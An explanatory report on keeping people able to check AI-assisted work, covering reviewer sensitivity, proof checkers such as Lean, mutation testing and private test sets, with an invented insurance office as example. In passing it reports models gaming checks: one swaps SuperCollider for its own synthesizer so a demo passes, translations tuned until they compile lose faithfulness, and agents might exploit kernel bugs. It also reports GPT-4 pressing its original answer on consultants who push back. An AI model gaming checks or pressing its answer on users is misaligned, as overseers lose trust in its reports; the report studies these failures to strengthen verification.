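# Keeping the ability to check AI-assisted work as models and tools change

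## What it takes to check AI-assisted work

Many people use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to draft reports, computer code, medical notes and letters. Some of these drafts contain errors, which are hard to see because a model writes false sentences as fluently as true ones. People who rely on the drafts need to find the errors before they cause harm. Verification capacity is the ability to detect a specified kind of error in AI-assisted work, at the volume the work arrives and quickly enough for the decisions that depend on it.

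The definition includes the kind of error, or error class, because skill at finding one kind is weak evidence of skill at finding another. A proofreader who catches every misspelling may miss every wrong date. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, therefore define human reviewers' capacity for one specified error at a time. The definition also includes volume because AI can multiply output overnight while the number of trained reviewers stays the same. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which software alone can check a fifth of the output and reviewers have time to check half of the rest, so 60 percent is checked (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) and 40 percent is not.

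### Misses, false alarms and sensitivity

In an invented example, an insurance office uses a hosted model (one that runs on the provider's computers) to draft 2,000 claim summaries a month. Each summary should give the claims handler the policy's coverage and exclusions. In 60 of the summaries (3 percent), the model leaves out an exclusion that matters to the claim. A reviewer checks every summary against the policy and flags 80 percent of the faulty ones (the hit rate) and 5 percent of the 1,940 sound ones (the false-alarm rate). So the reviewer catches 48 errors, misses 12, and wrongly flags 97 good summaries.

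Eighty percent is a generous assumption. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a study of omissions in AI-written clinical notes, collects the published figures for human readers. In one experiment, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions researchers had planted. In another, clinicians with the source document beside them found about half.

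Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that describes how observers pick signals out of noise, combines the two rates into one measure. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply it to people who check AI-assisted work. Suppose that each summary arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. For sound summaries the suspicion scatters in a bell curve around a low average; for faulty ones it scatters in a curve of the same width around a higher average. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

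d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The 80 percent hit rate gives 0.842 and the 5 percent false-alarm rate gives −1.645, so this reviewer's d′ is about 2.49. A checker who flags faulty and sound work equally often has a d′ of zero.

| Checker in the invented office | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | Sound summaries flagged | d′ |
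|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | 80% | 5% | 48 | 12 | 97 | 2.49 |
| The same reviewer with a lower threshold | 95% | 20% | 57 | 3 | 388 | 2.49 |
| Someone who flags 80% at random, unread | 80% | 80% | 48 | 12 | 1,552 | 0 |

The bottom row shows why a hit rate means nothing without a false-alarm rate, because a person who never opens a summary can match the reviewer's 48 catches. Real evaluations have the same problem. Fox and colleagues found that a common method of scoring completeness, with its most natural flagging rule, flags 98.7 percent of notes that are missing nothing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI reviewing systems on them. The best system caught 71 of the errors and made 512 comments. Litvak acknowledges not measuring how many of those comments were wrong, so the system's d′ is unknown.

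The top two rows describe the same person, with the same skill, following two different policies about when to flag. Which policy is better depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Peh and colleagues give the standard rule for choosing a threshold, and it can also be used in reverse, to work out from a reviewer's threshold how the two harms would have to compare for that threshold to be right. With 97 sound summaries for every 3 faulty ones, the reviewer's present threshold is right if a missed exclusion is about 12 times as harmful to the office as a needless flag, and the lower threshold is right if it is about 88 times as harmful.

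The share of flags that are correct also depends on the model's error rate, even when the reviewer's skill does not change. Now, one flag in three is correct (48 of 145). If a better model cut omissions to 1 percent, the same reviewer would catch 16 of the 20 omissions and wrongly flag 99 summaries, so about one flag in seven would be correct.

Measuring d′ requires a fair number of cases whose faults someone already knows. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases leaves a standard error of about 0.25. That is precise enough to tell a good reviewer from a poor one, but not to detect a small decline.

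### What the term leaves out

Having a reviewer on the organisation chart does not show that an organisation can check AI-assisted work, because the reviewer may be unable to recognise the relevant errors. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But as Gan and Gan point out, the Act does not specify how those people keep their competence once AI does the routine work. Reviewer numbers can also mislead, because review depends on other roles too. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose by 59.8 percent and the list of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who reconcile the reviews and help reach decisions, grew by only 31.9 percent, so each had more papers to handle on average.

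People can trust a tool with or without good reason. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Only 11 percent found AI results very trustworthy, and about three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they checked at least sometimes. The odds of trusting AI results were 21 times as high among respondents who thought AI very or extremely useful as among those who thought it useless. These figures don't measure how many errors people found.

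Spotting that a machine wrote a text is a different skill from finding errors in it, though researchers measure both with the same formula. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) reports d′ for people guessing which of their teammates were AI systems, so the "signal" in that study is a machine author. The insurance reviewer is looking for a missing exclusion, whether an AI or a colleague wrote the summary.

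Providers also test their own models for dangerous abilities and general performance. These tests use the provider's cases and list of errors, and the provider has never seen the insurance office's policies. Results can fail to carry over even between very similar kinds of work. Fox and colleagues calibrated an automated omission checker on constructed clinical notes, where it wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of complete notes. On notes from three commercial products, the same rule flagged 44.2 percent of those in which a separate panel had found nothing wrong. Some of these flags may have been correct, since the panel could have overlooked omissions, but an office that planned its staffing around the lower figure would have had far more flags to review than it expected.

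### The parts of a working check

A check needs a specification, evidence, instruments, human skill and the authority to reject. Losing any one of them can make the rest useless.

The specification states what the work must do or satisfy. Fox and colleagues used an automated checker in production whose instructions listed omissions among the things *not* to flag, so it could follow them and still pass a note that left out the patient's allergy. Deleting that line did not help, and explicitly telling the checker to flag serious omissions moved its threshold without making it reliable. A sound specification is therefore necessary but not enough. It is also hard to write. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) separates applying a list of acceptable answers from writing a complete one, and finds that writing the list is the hard part. People who work from a list won't notice what it leaves out,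 so if the insurance office's list of exclusions omits flood damage, nobody using it will check for that exclusion.

Evidence is whatever the checker compares the work with. A reviewer who sees the summary but not the policy has almost no chance of catching an omission, because nothing on the page shows that a sentence is missing. The systems in Litvak's experiment saw only the altered papers, and the seven planted errors that every system missed were all deletions. Sometimes developers don't release the evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 AI systems that carry out scientific research. The developers of 83 percent had released the code, but only 38 percent had released the random seeds or execution records that an outsider needs to reproduce a run. Evidence can also be wrong. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes that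 researchers use as reference answers, and every one differed materially from the transcript of its consultation.

Instruments are the tools that run the check, such as a test program, a scanner, a second AI model or, in the insurance office, the software that shows the right policy beside each summary. Their failure is easy to overlook because the work can still be produced without them. Gan and Gan give the example of code that compiles normally even though the security scanner has failed to analyse it.

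A reviewer who has all the documents but lacks the skill to check them may judge by appearances. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), an essay on AI in university mathematics, cites research on undergraduates judging whether purported proofs were valid. Their accuracy could be poor, and they sometimes relied on layout, symbols or apparent authority instead of the logic.

Authority is the power to stop the work or send it back. In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh recalls a problem David Woods described in 1985, in which automation takes over practical control of a task while a human remains responsible for it. Feigh argues that workers who answer for AI-assisted output must have the time, training and authority to verify it. If the insurance reviewer can only attach a comment, and the handlers pay claims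 before reading comments, the 48 catches don't stop any payments.

### Bounded and unbounded checks

Checking takes much more skill for some tasks than for others. Osano calls a check bounded if it confirms an answer locally and with little effort, without redoing the work. These checks have a known procedure and a clear end. A student who could not find an eigenvector of a matrix (a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks) can still multiply the matrix by a proposed vector and see whether the result is a multiple of that vector. Likewise, a student can substitute a proposed solution into a differential equation, or notice that a probability exceeds one.

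Osano's examples of unbounded checks include deciding whether a population grows exponentially or levels off along a logistic curve, and whether a step in a proof is valid or merely plausible. Substitution cannot settle these questions, and answering them takes roughly the competence needed to do the work. Osano concludes that students should delegate to AI no more than they can verify. Feigh adds that a writer usually knows when a draft is finished, but a checker does not know whether an error exists, where it might be or what form it takes, and so has no obvious place to stop.

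An unbounded question can sometimes be turned into a bounded one. Whether a proof step is valid is an unbounded question for someone reading prose, but if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program can settle it mechanically. Fox and colleagues achieved something similar, with less certainty, for clinical notes. When asked whether anything was missing, their best single-question checker flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with omissions and 6.5 percent of the complete ones, a d′ of about 0.13, which is close to guessing. They then had models list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. This procedure flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and 2.7 percent of the complete ones, a d′ of about 1.24. That is a large improvement, although the procedure still missed about three quarters of the notes with omissions.

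The insurance office could do the same by listing every exclusion in a policy and looking for each one in the summary. Someone would still have to judge which exclusions are relevant to a particular claim, and that work would still have no fixed limit.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

Much of the optimism about AI-assisted work rests on the belief that checking an answer takes less effort than producing it, which is true for only some tasks. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check. Formal proofs are at least as favourable, since software can check them without a loss of attention. Wei also lists tasks where checking takes about as much work as producing the answer, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, and tasks where it takes more. For example, fact-checking every statement in an essay can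 take longer than writing it.

People can also build an advantage in checking. Wei observes that an answer key makes a competition problem easy to mark and that a good set of tests makes a program easy to check. Somebody had to write the key and the tests, so part of the effort came earlier.

Experiments on models give the belief some support, but less than it seems. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models check their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step, and compared their judgments with those of human annotators. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving the problems. But a model that approved every step would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps that were right, so its two shares would be equal. The higher checking scores therefore show only that the models did better than they would have by approving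 every step.

The evidence is mixed on whether research tasks are easier to check than to do. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) studied questions that take long searches to answer, such as naming a video game that meets a string of conditions. A few web searches can confirm that a proposed game meets them, including its release year, and the paper finds that the advantage of checking over searching grows as the questions get harder. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses research delegated to AI agents, argues that people checking literature summaries or scripts that someone else wrote do nearly as much mental work as before, because they must reconstruct the reasoning.

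The two accounts are compatible, because a literature review contains more than one kind of claim. Checking that a cited paper exists and reports a certain figure is a limited task, but checking that the review has left out no important paper and has weighed the conflicting ones fairly takes someone who knows the field.

A strategy memo is even harder to check. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) uses a dartboard to explain why. A larger board is easier to hit, but its exact edge is still difficult to trace. Similarly, hundreds of different memos might be acceptable, so producing one is easy, but deciding whether a borderline memo is acceptable is hard. Questioning the model that wrote the memo doesn't help much either. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh describes a study in which 72 consultants tried to validate the output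 of GPT-4, now an old model, on a business problem. The harder they pushed back, the more insistently its replies supported the original answer. Walsh advises validating the output outside the chat.

### What changes

A check that works today can stop working even if the people who run it make no mistakes, because four things around it can change. The model changes when its provider updates or retires it, sometimes without notice. Several model names in Litvak's experiment, for example, were undated, and providers swap in new versions under such names. The product around the model changes when someone edits its standing instructions, its search function or the software that feeds it documents. The checking tools change when a supplier replaces the model inside an automated checker, or when a scanner stops covering part of the material. The work itself changes when the insurance office starts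 to sell a new kind of policy, with exclusions that its test cases don't cover and its reviewer hasn't seen before.

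## Proofs, tests and other checks that do not rely on an AI model

Some checks still work when a provider replaces a model, because their results depend only on the work and a fixed procedure. A program that adds up the month's payments and compares the sum with the ledger gives the same result whether an old model, a new model or a clerk prepared the figures. Such checks usually take little effort to repeat, so the insurance office can run them on all 2,000 summaries instead of a sample. However, each check tests something narrow, which may not be what the user cares about.

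| Check | What the software does | An error it catches | An error it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation of totals | Adds up the parts and compares the sum with a figure from elsewhere | A payment missing from a report | Two mistakes that cancel out |
| Source look-up | Searches for the cited work and the quoted words | An invented article or an altered quotation | A real article that does not support the claim |
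| Type check | Confirms that each operation in a program receives the right kind of data | A date where an amount belongs | An amount in the wrong currency, if the program treats both currencies as plain numbers |
| Software test | Runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one | A wrong payout in the tested case | A wrong payout in a case that nobody tested |
| Proof checker | Confirms that every step follows by fixed logical rules | An invalid step anywhere in the proof | A valid proof of the wrong statement |

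LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) cites 2008 research by Capers Jones in which most forms of testing found about 30 percent of latent defects, while formal inspections by people found 60 to 65 percent. Proof checking is the strongest check in the table because a proof can cover every case, not only those someone chose to test. That also makes it the best example of what such checks leave open.

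### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's kernel is a small program that accepts or rejects finished proofs. Lean treats a statement as a type, meaning a description that objects can fit, and the objects that fit it are the statement's proofs. To check a proof, the kernel works out the object's type and compares it with the statement the author declared.

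Suppose Lean's library already contains a theorem that the square of every even number is even. The theorem works like a function: given a number n and a proof that n is even, it returns a proof that n × n is even. An author who wants to prove that 36 is even submits this theorem, applied to the number 6 and to an earlier proof that 6 is even. The kernel then does the following:

1. It looks up the theorem and finds that it requires a number and a proof that this number is even.
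2. It confirms that 6 is a number and puts 6 in place of n.
3. It works out what the earlier proof establishes, and finds that it establishes what the theorem requires, that 6 is even.
4. It concludes that the whole expression proves that 6 × 6 is even.
5. It compares this with the declared statement, that 36 is even. The two look different, so it computes 6 × 6, gets 36, and accepts the proof.

If the author had supplied a proof that 8 is even, the third step would have failed and the kernel would have rejected it, however persuasive the explanation. Long proofs consist of the same operations repeated an enormous number of times.

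It does not matter who or what wrote a proof, because Lean's kernel checks every step of the complete proof itself. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that even the part of Lean that turns readable code into proof objects is untrusted by design. The kernel has to reject a bad proof even when someone bypasses that part and submits the object directly. So if a model fails ten thousand times before it finds a proof, the failures use computing time but do not make the final proof less reliable.

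### What the computer checked and what people did

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Models from Anthropic had produced the proof. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that it is 17.4 million lines long. That is far more than anyone could read in the time it took to check the proof.

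*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports the results of the automated checks. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written checker called nanoda accepted the full proof in under half an hour. Sutherland, a mathematician, ran these checks with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. The verdicts do not depend on Claude's judgement, because the checkers produced them and dozens of other people also compiled the library.

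People still had to make sure that the theorem was the right one. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the Lean and Mathlib communities did this. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Volunteers put that statement into a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. People therefore had to understand only one statement and its definitions, while software checked the 17 million lines. The communities certified the result within about a day, but Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to explain the ideas to themselves.

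On November 23, Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists had spent decades looking for a deterministic method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their account that AI generated the main ideas entirely, and that they carefully verified the argument before simplifying and clarifying it. Confidence in their result therefore depends on specialists who can follow the argument, and that skill can fade. But readers get an explanation that people have edited for clarity, which the Riemann library does not offer. Some papers provide both this kind of explanation and a proof that a computer can check. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), another AI-assisted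 paper on network algorithms, comes with Lean files for its shortest-path results.

Machine-checked results have the better record so far. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. According to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. Aaronson knows of no AI result with a Lean certificate that has needed retraction. But this record covers only a few weeks, and a sign error is the kind of mistake that Lean's kernel catches best.

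### Errors in the checker

Proof checkers are programs and can contain bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof because the kernel failed to check one argument in a certain kind of definition. Another checker, Nanoda, did check that argument, but it also accepted the disproof because the copy used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed.

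In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), the logician Lawrence Paulson takes this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers, and he knows of no case in which one caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura, however, reports that after the Collatz episode an OpenAI model specialised in cybersecurity helped to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Experts went looking for these flaws, so they do not contradict Paulson's point about false theorems in actual use. But a second checker would have rejected proofs that exploited them, provided that the user kept it up to date.

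Lean now includes con-leche, a kernel with its own machine-checked proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A single command rechecks a proof with this kernel and several others. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), it was built because discovered bugs had spiked as AI models became good at finding them, and because of a worry that AI agents might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. For most users, an error in the statement being proved is now a more pressing concern than a bug in the kernel.

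### When the check passes and the intention fails

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot confirm that the statement means what its author intended. The Xena Project post illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A short Lean version looks right to a casual reader but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. People would soon notice this mistake, because every attempt to prove the statement would fail.

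A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous, because the statement can then be proved. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately makes this mistake with Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The altered version in effect requires two primes whose sum minus the target is zero. This is the same condition in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean, subtraction between natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. The primes 3 and 3, which add up to 6, therefore satisfy the statement for 20 and every other even number from 6 upwards. Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because it does establish the altered statement. When Karazoupis tested the pair on 999,998 even numbers, it gave the correct sum only for 6.

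Trying the statement on the number 20 would have revealed the problem. Testing examples this way is useful for any specification, but it works only when someone can compute them. Swapping the order of "there is" and "for every" can cause a similar problem. *The Faithfulness Gap (2026)* uses the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum, meaning that one point is at least as high as every other. A careless translation might require only that for every point there is some point at least as high, which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself.

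Sam Aaron, a programmer interviewed by LeadDev, ran into the same problem in software. Aaron asked a model to make SuperCollider, a sound-synthesis program, run inside a web browser. The model returned a demo that played sound, but it had replaced SuperCollider with a synthesizer of its own. The demo would have passed a test that only checked for sound. To catch the substitution, someone would have had to think of it in advance and write a test that checked whether SuperCollider's code was running.

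Reading the specification can also be a large job. Axiom, an AI company, recently announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the Xena Project post reports that its writer has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. Software specifications have the same difficulty. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking (2026)* reports that the developers of seL4, an operating-system core with a formal proof of correctness, had to revise its specification many times before it matched the behaviour they intended.

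### How often translations misstate the original

Model-written translations into Lean have often been wrong. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent based on GPT-5.2, which could read the compiler's error messages and search the library, produced 198 translations that compiled. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro graded how faithful each translation was, and three people then reviewed all 67 that at least one of the two models had rejected. By majority, the reviewers confirmed that 54 misstated the original, so at least 27 percent of the translations that compiled were wrong.

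Newer models seem to do much better. Working without tools, GPT-6 Astra wrote translations that compiled 94 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote ones that compiled 96 percent of the time. An automatic judge rejected 54 of them, but two AI models reviewed those 54 and found only 4 real errors. The overall error rate is still unknown because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted. Opus 5.5 was also one of the two reviewers, and Astra and Opus 5.5 may both have seen the textbooks in training.

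An average error rate can also understate the problem, because translation may go wrong most often when the original is faulty. *LeanSide (2026)* describes a system that translates the steps of students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (under 2 percent) but 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19 percent). A common cause was automatic repair. When a student forgot to transpose a matrix, for instance, the translated step would not compile, so the system corrected the slip and removed the error that the check was supposed to find.

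The same thing can happen to a whole proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written one. A machine-checked theorem stands even if its written explanation is faulty, but someone who wants to reuse a step from the written argument cannot rely on the Lean file to confirm that step. In other cases, the Lean code does not contain a statement of the paper's main result at all. This is true for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, according to the Xena Project post. OpenAI did not claim that the code covered these results, but a reader who sees that a paper has Lean code could easily assume that it does.

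### Measuring a set of tests

Mutation testing measures how good a program's tests are by planting faults in the program. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a minus sign replaced by a plus sign. It then runs the tests on every mutant. A mutant is killed if at least one test fails on it. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of mutants that behave differently from the original program.

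Suppose the insurance office uses a short program to calculate payouts. If the damage is no greater than the excess (the part of a loss the customer pays), the payout is zero. Otherwise, the payout is the damage minus the excess, up to the policy's limit. The office has two tests, both with an excess of £200 and a limit of £5,000. Damage of £1,000 should give a payout of £800, and damage of £100 should give nothing.

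| Planted fault | First test (expects £800) | Second test (expects £0) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the excess instead of subtracting it | £1,200 | £0 | Killed |
| Pays the limit whenever the loss is below it | £5,000 | £0 | Killed |
| Pays the full damage when it is below the excess | £800 | £100 | Killed |
| Pays nothing when the damage is above the excess | £0 | £0 | Killed |
| Ignores the limit | £800 | £0 | Survives |
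| Applies the zero rule only when damage is strictly below the excess | £800 | £0 | Survives |

The last fault never changes a payout, because damage equal to the excess gives zero under either rule. Testers leave such equivalent mutants out of the score, although it can take some thought to recognise them. The tests killed four of the remaining five, so the score is 80 percent. The other fault survived because neither test involves a loss above the limit. A third test, in which damage of £9,000 should give a payout of £5,000, kills that mutant and raises the score to 100 percent. Measuring only the share of the program's lines that the tests run would not have revealed this gap, since the first two tests already run both branches of the rule.

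Mutation testing does not check the specification, so tests can get a perfect score even when the program lacks a required rule. If the policy pays at most £1,500 for jewellery and nobody wrote that limit into the program, there is no line to alter, so no mutant will reveal the omission. Planted faults also tend to be small slips, whereas a model can misunderstand the whole task, as Aaron's did. An office can measure its human reviewers in a similar way, by planting errors in the documents they review.

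### How these checks go stale

Tests need updating when requirements change. If the office raises its excess from £200 to £250, the first test will fail a correct program that pays £750 and pass an outdated one that pays £800. Staff who see the failure may copy the new output into the test as the expected result. That is safe only if someone has worked out the right answer independently, because otherwise the test will pass even if the program is wrong.

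Changes in the underlying software can also alter the result of a check when the work stays the same. The website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* publishes 26 small Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them, but under a new release of Lean two no longer compiled, and eight theorems in the others listed an axiom that the site's pages had left out. In one example, the theorem's meaning had not changed, and Lean had only used different library results to prove it. A rule that rejects any proof with an unexpected axiom would wrongly reject this one. The site's owners also found 13 statements on their pages that went beyond what the files proved, an error that no kernel could have detected.

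As the work grows, a check can need more computing resources than its users have. The Xena Project post describes running out of memory while trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and being unable to say anything about the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura warns that the current way of running outside checkers will not scale to the billion-line libraries that some Lean users are already proposing.

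New models change how reliably passing a check shows that work is correct, even if the check stays the same. The models may make kinds of mistakes that nobody wrote tests for, or adjust their work until it passes. Zhang and colleagues measured the second effect. Working without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them as faithful (83 percent). When the model could see the compiler's messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127 (63 percent). The model produced many more faithful translations, but successful compilation became weaker evidence that a translation was faithful. Users can limit this effect by hiding some tests from the model, though hidden tests also become less reliable with repeated use.

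### The insurance office's exclusions

The office can use software to check that the model has dealt with every exclusion in a policy, but not that the summary includes every *relevant* one. Suppose a policy has 14 numbered exclusions. The office requires the model to put each one either in the summary or in a separate list of exclusions it has set aside, with a reason. If the summary contains 3 and the list contains the other 11, all 14 are accounted for. If exclusion 9 is in neither, software can detect the omission, whichever model wrote the summary. Software can also confirm that the quoted wording matches the policy and that the policy was in force on the date of the loss.

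Some decisions about relevance can also become fixed rules. If an exclusion applies to homes left empty for more than 60 days and the claim file records the dates, a program can calculate whether it applies. An exclusion for gradual deterioration is harder to reduce to a rule. The model might judge it irrelevant to a pipe that had leaked for months, and the count, wording and dates would still be correct. A person has to catch that mistake, but the reviewer can now examine a list of 11 decisions instead of having to notice a missing sentence.

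The total of 14 must come from the office's own policy records. If the model counts only 13 exclusions in the policy and accounts for all 13, the numbers will agree even though the summary may be missing one. The records must also include later amendments, since one that adds a fifteenth exclusion makes the old total wrong.

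## Private test sets and when they expire

Experienced people can decide whether an exclusion matters to a claim even when software cannot do so by a fixed rule. If they do this for a few hundred past claims and keep their answers, the insurance office can give those claims to any model and compare its summaries with the answers. A private test set is a collection like this one, of cases with trusted answers that a user keeps to score the AI doing the work. When the provider replaces the model, the office can use the same set to decide whether to accept the replacement. The answers do go out of date, though, and a high score doesn't show whether they have.

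### Building the set

The cases should come from real work. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *Q: How many examples do I need for an eval?*, advise reading about 100 varied records of an AI system's use and noting anything that seems wrong from the user's point of view. At least the first 30 should be read without AI help, because a model's early suggestions can bias the reader. The reader then groups the notes into named error classes and continues until new records reveal no new classes. In the insurance office, the classes might include omitted exclusions, wrong dates of loss and limits copied from last year's policy. A class called "poor summary" would not help much, because two careful people could apply it differently.

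Each case needs an input, an expected result and a reason. In a case that tests for omissions, the input is the claim file and the policy with all its amendments. The expected result is a list of the exclusions that the summary must mention, and the reason for each is the fact in the file that makes it relevant. Labellers should work from the policy rather than the summary a colleague wrote at the time, which may also be wrong. Fox and colleagues found errors in the clinicians' notes they audited.

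The test set also has to penalise summaries that include too much. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, warns that a team that tests only whether its system searches the web when it should may end up with one that searches for almost everything. Similarly, a test set that checks only for omissions would pass a summary that copies out all 14 of a policy's exclusions, even though that summary is no help to the claims handler. Some cases should therefore list exclusions that the summary ought to leave out.

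Anthropic's standard for a good case is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. To test this, two reviewers have to label the same work without seeing each other's labels. The overall agreement rate can mislead when errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers label 200 summaries. Both pass 186 and both flag 6, while one alone flags 5 more and the other alone flags 3. They agree on 96 percent of the summaries, but on only 6 of the 14 that either of them flagged.

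The reviewers should go through the 8 disputed summaries together, and a third person should decide any they cannot settle. Each decision then becomes a rule in the labelling instructions, such as that a summary must mention the empty-home exclusion whenever the file does not show who was living there. If the experts still disagree, the office should drop the case. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of a public programming test, used a more elaborate version of this procedure. Five engineers judged each doubtful task before seeing an automated analysis of it, and they sent disagreements for further investigation.

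The marking also needs to be tested, by giving it an answer known to be right. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. One reason was that the marking rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed this and other faults and ran the model in less restrictive software, it scored 95 percent.

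The office should keep part of the set unseen. If staff reword the model's instructions until it passes a case, that case no longer shows how the model will do on claims nobody has tuned it for. With 600 labelled cases, the office might use 200 for day-to-day adjustments and run the other 400 only when it has to accept or reject a change.

### A small set for one person

Someone who works alone, such as a freelancer who uses a model to summarise contracts, can manage with far fewer test cases. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Whenever the model makes a mistake that matters, the freelancer saves the contract and writes down what the summary should have contained. The set should also include a few contracts that the model handled well. Without a second labeller, the freelancer can relabel everything a few weeks later without looking at the first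 labels, and reconsider any that changed. It also helps to set aside ten cases and not use them while adjusting the instructions.

A set this small can expose a gross failure, such as a new model that stops reporting termination dates, but it can't be used to estimate how often the model is wrong. The freelancer chose the cases because they had caused trouble, so the failure rate on them is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary contracts. Even a random sample of this size would be too small for a reliable estimate.

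| Random cases, all correct | Highest error rate still plausible (95 percent upper bound) | Chance of this clean result if the model really errs 3 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 54% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 22% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.01% |

The middle column shows the error rate that would produce no errors only 5 percent of the time. With an error rate p and n independent cases, the chance of no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 for 300 cases gives a p of 0.99 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer, 1 percent for 300 cases.

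The bound covers only the kind of work the cases represent. If 6 of the 300 clean results are for flood claims, the upper bound for flood claims is 39 percent. The cases must also be independent. Three hundred claims under the same dozen policies contain less information than 300 claims under different policies, because a model that misreads a clause may misread it every time it appears.

### Comparing an old model with a new one

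Suppose the provider offers the insurance office a new model. The office runs both models on its 400 hidden cases, which cover dates and amounts as well as exclusions. The old model gets 376 right (94 percent) and the new one 380 (95 percent).

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 366 | 10 | 376 |
| Old model wrong | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Total | 380 | 20 | 400 |

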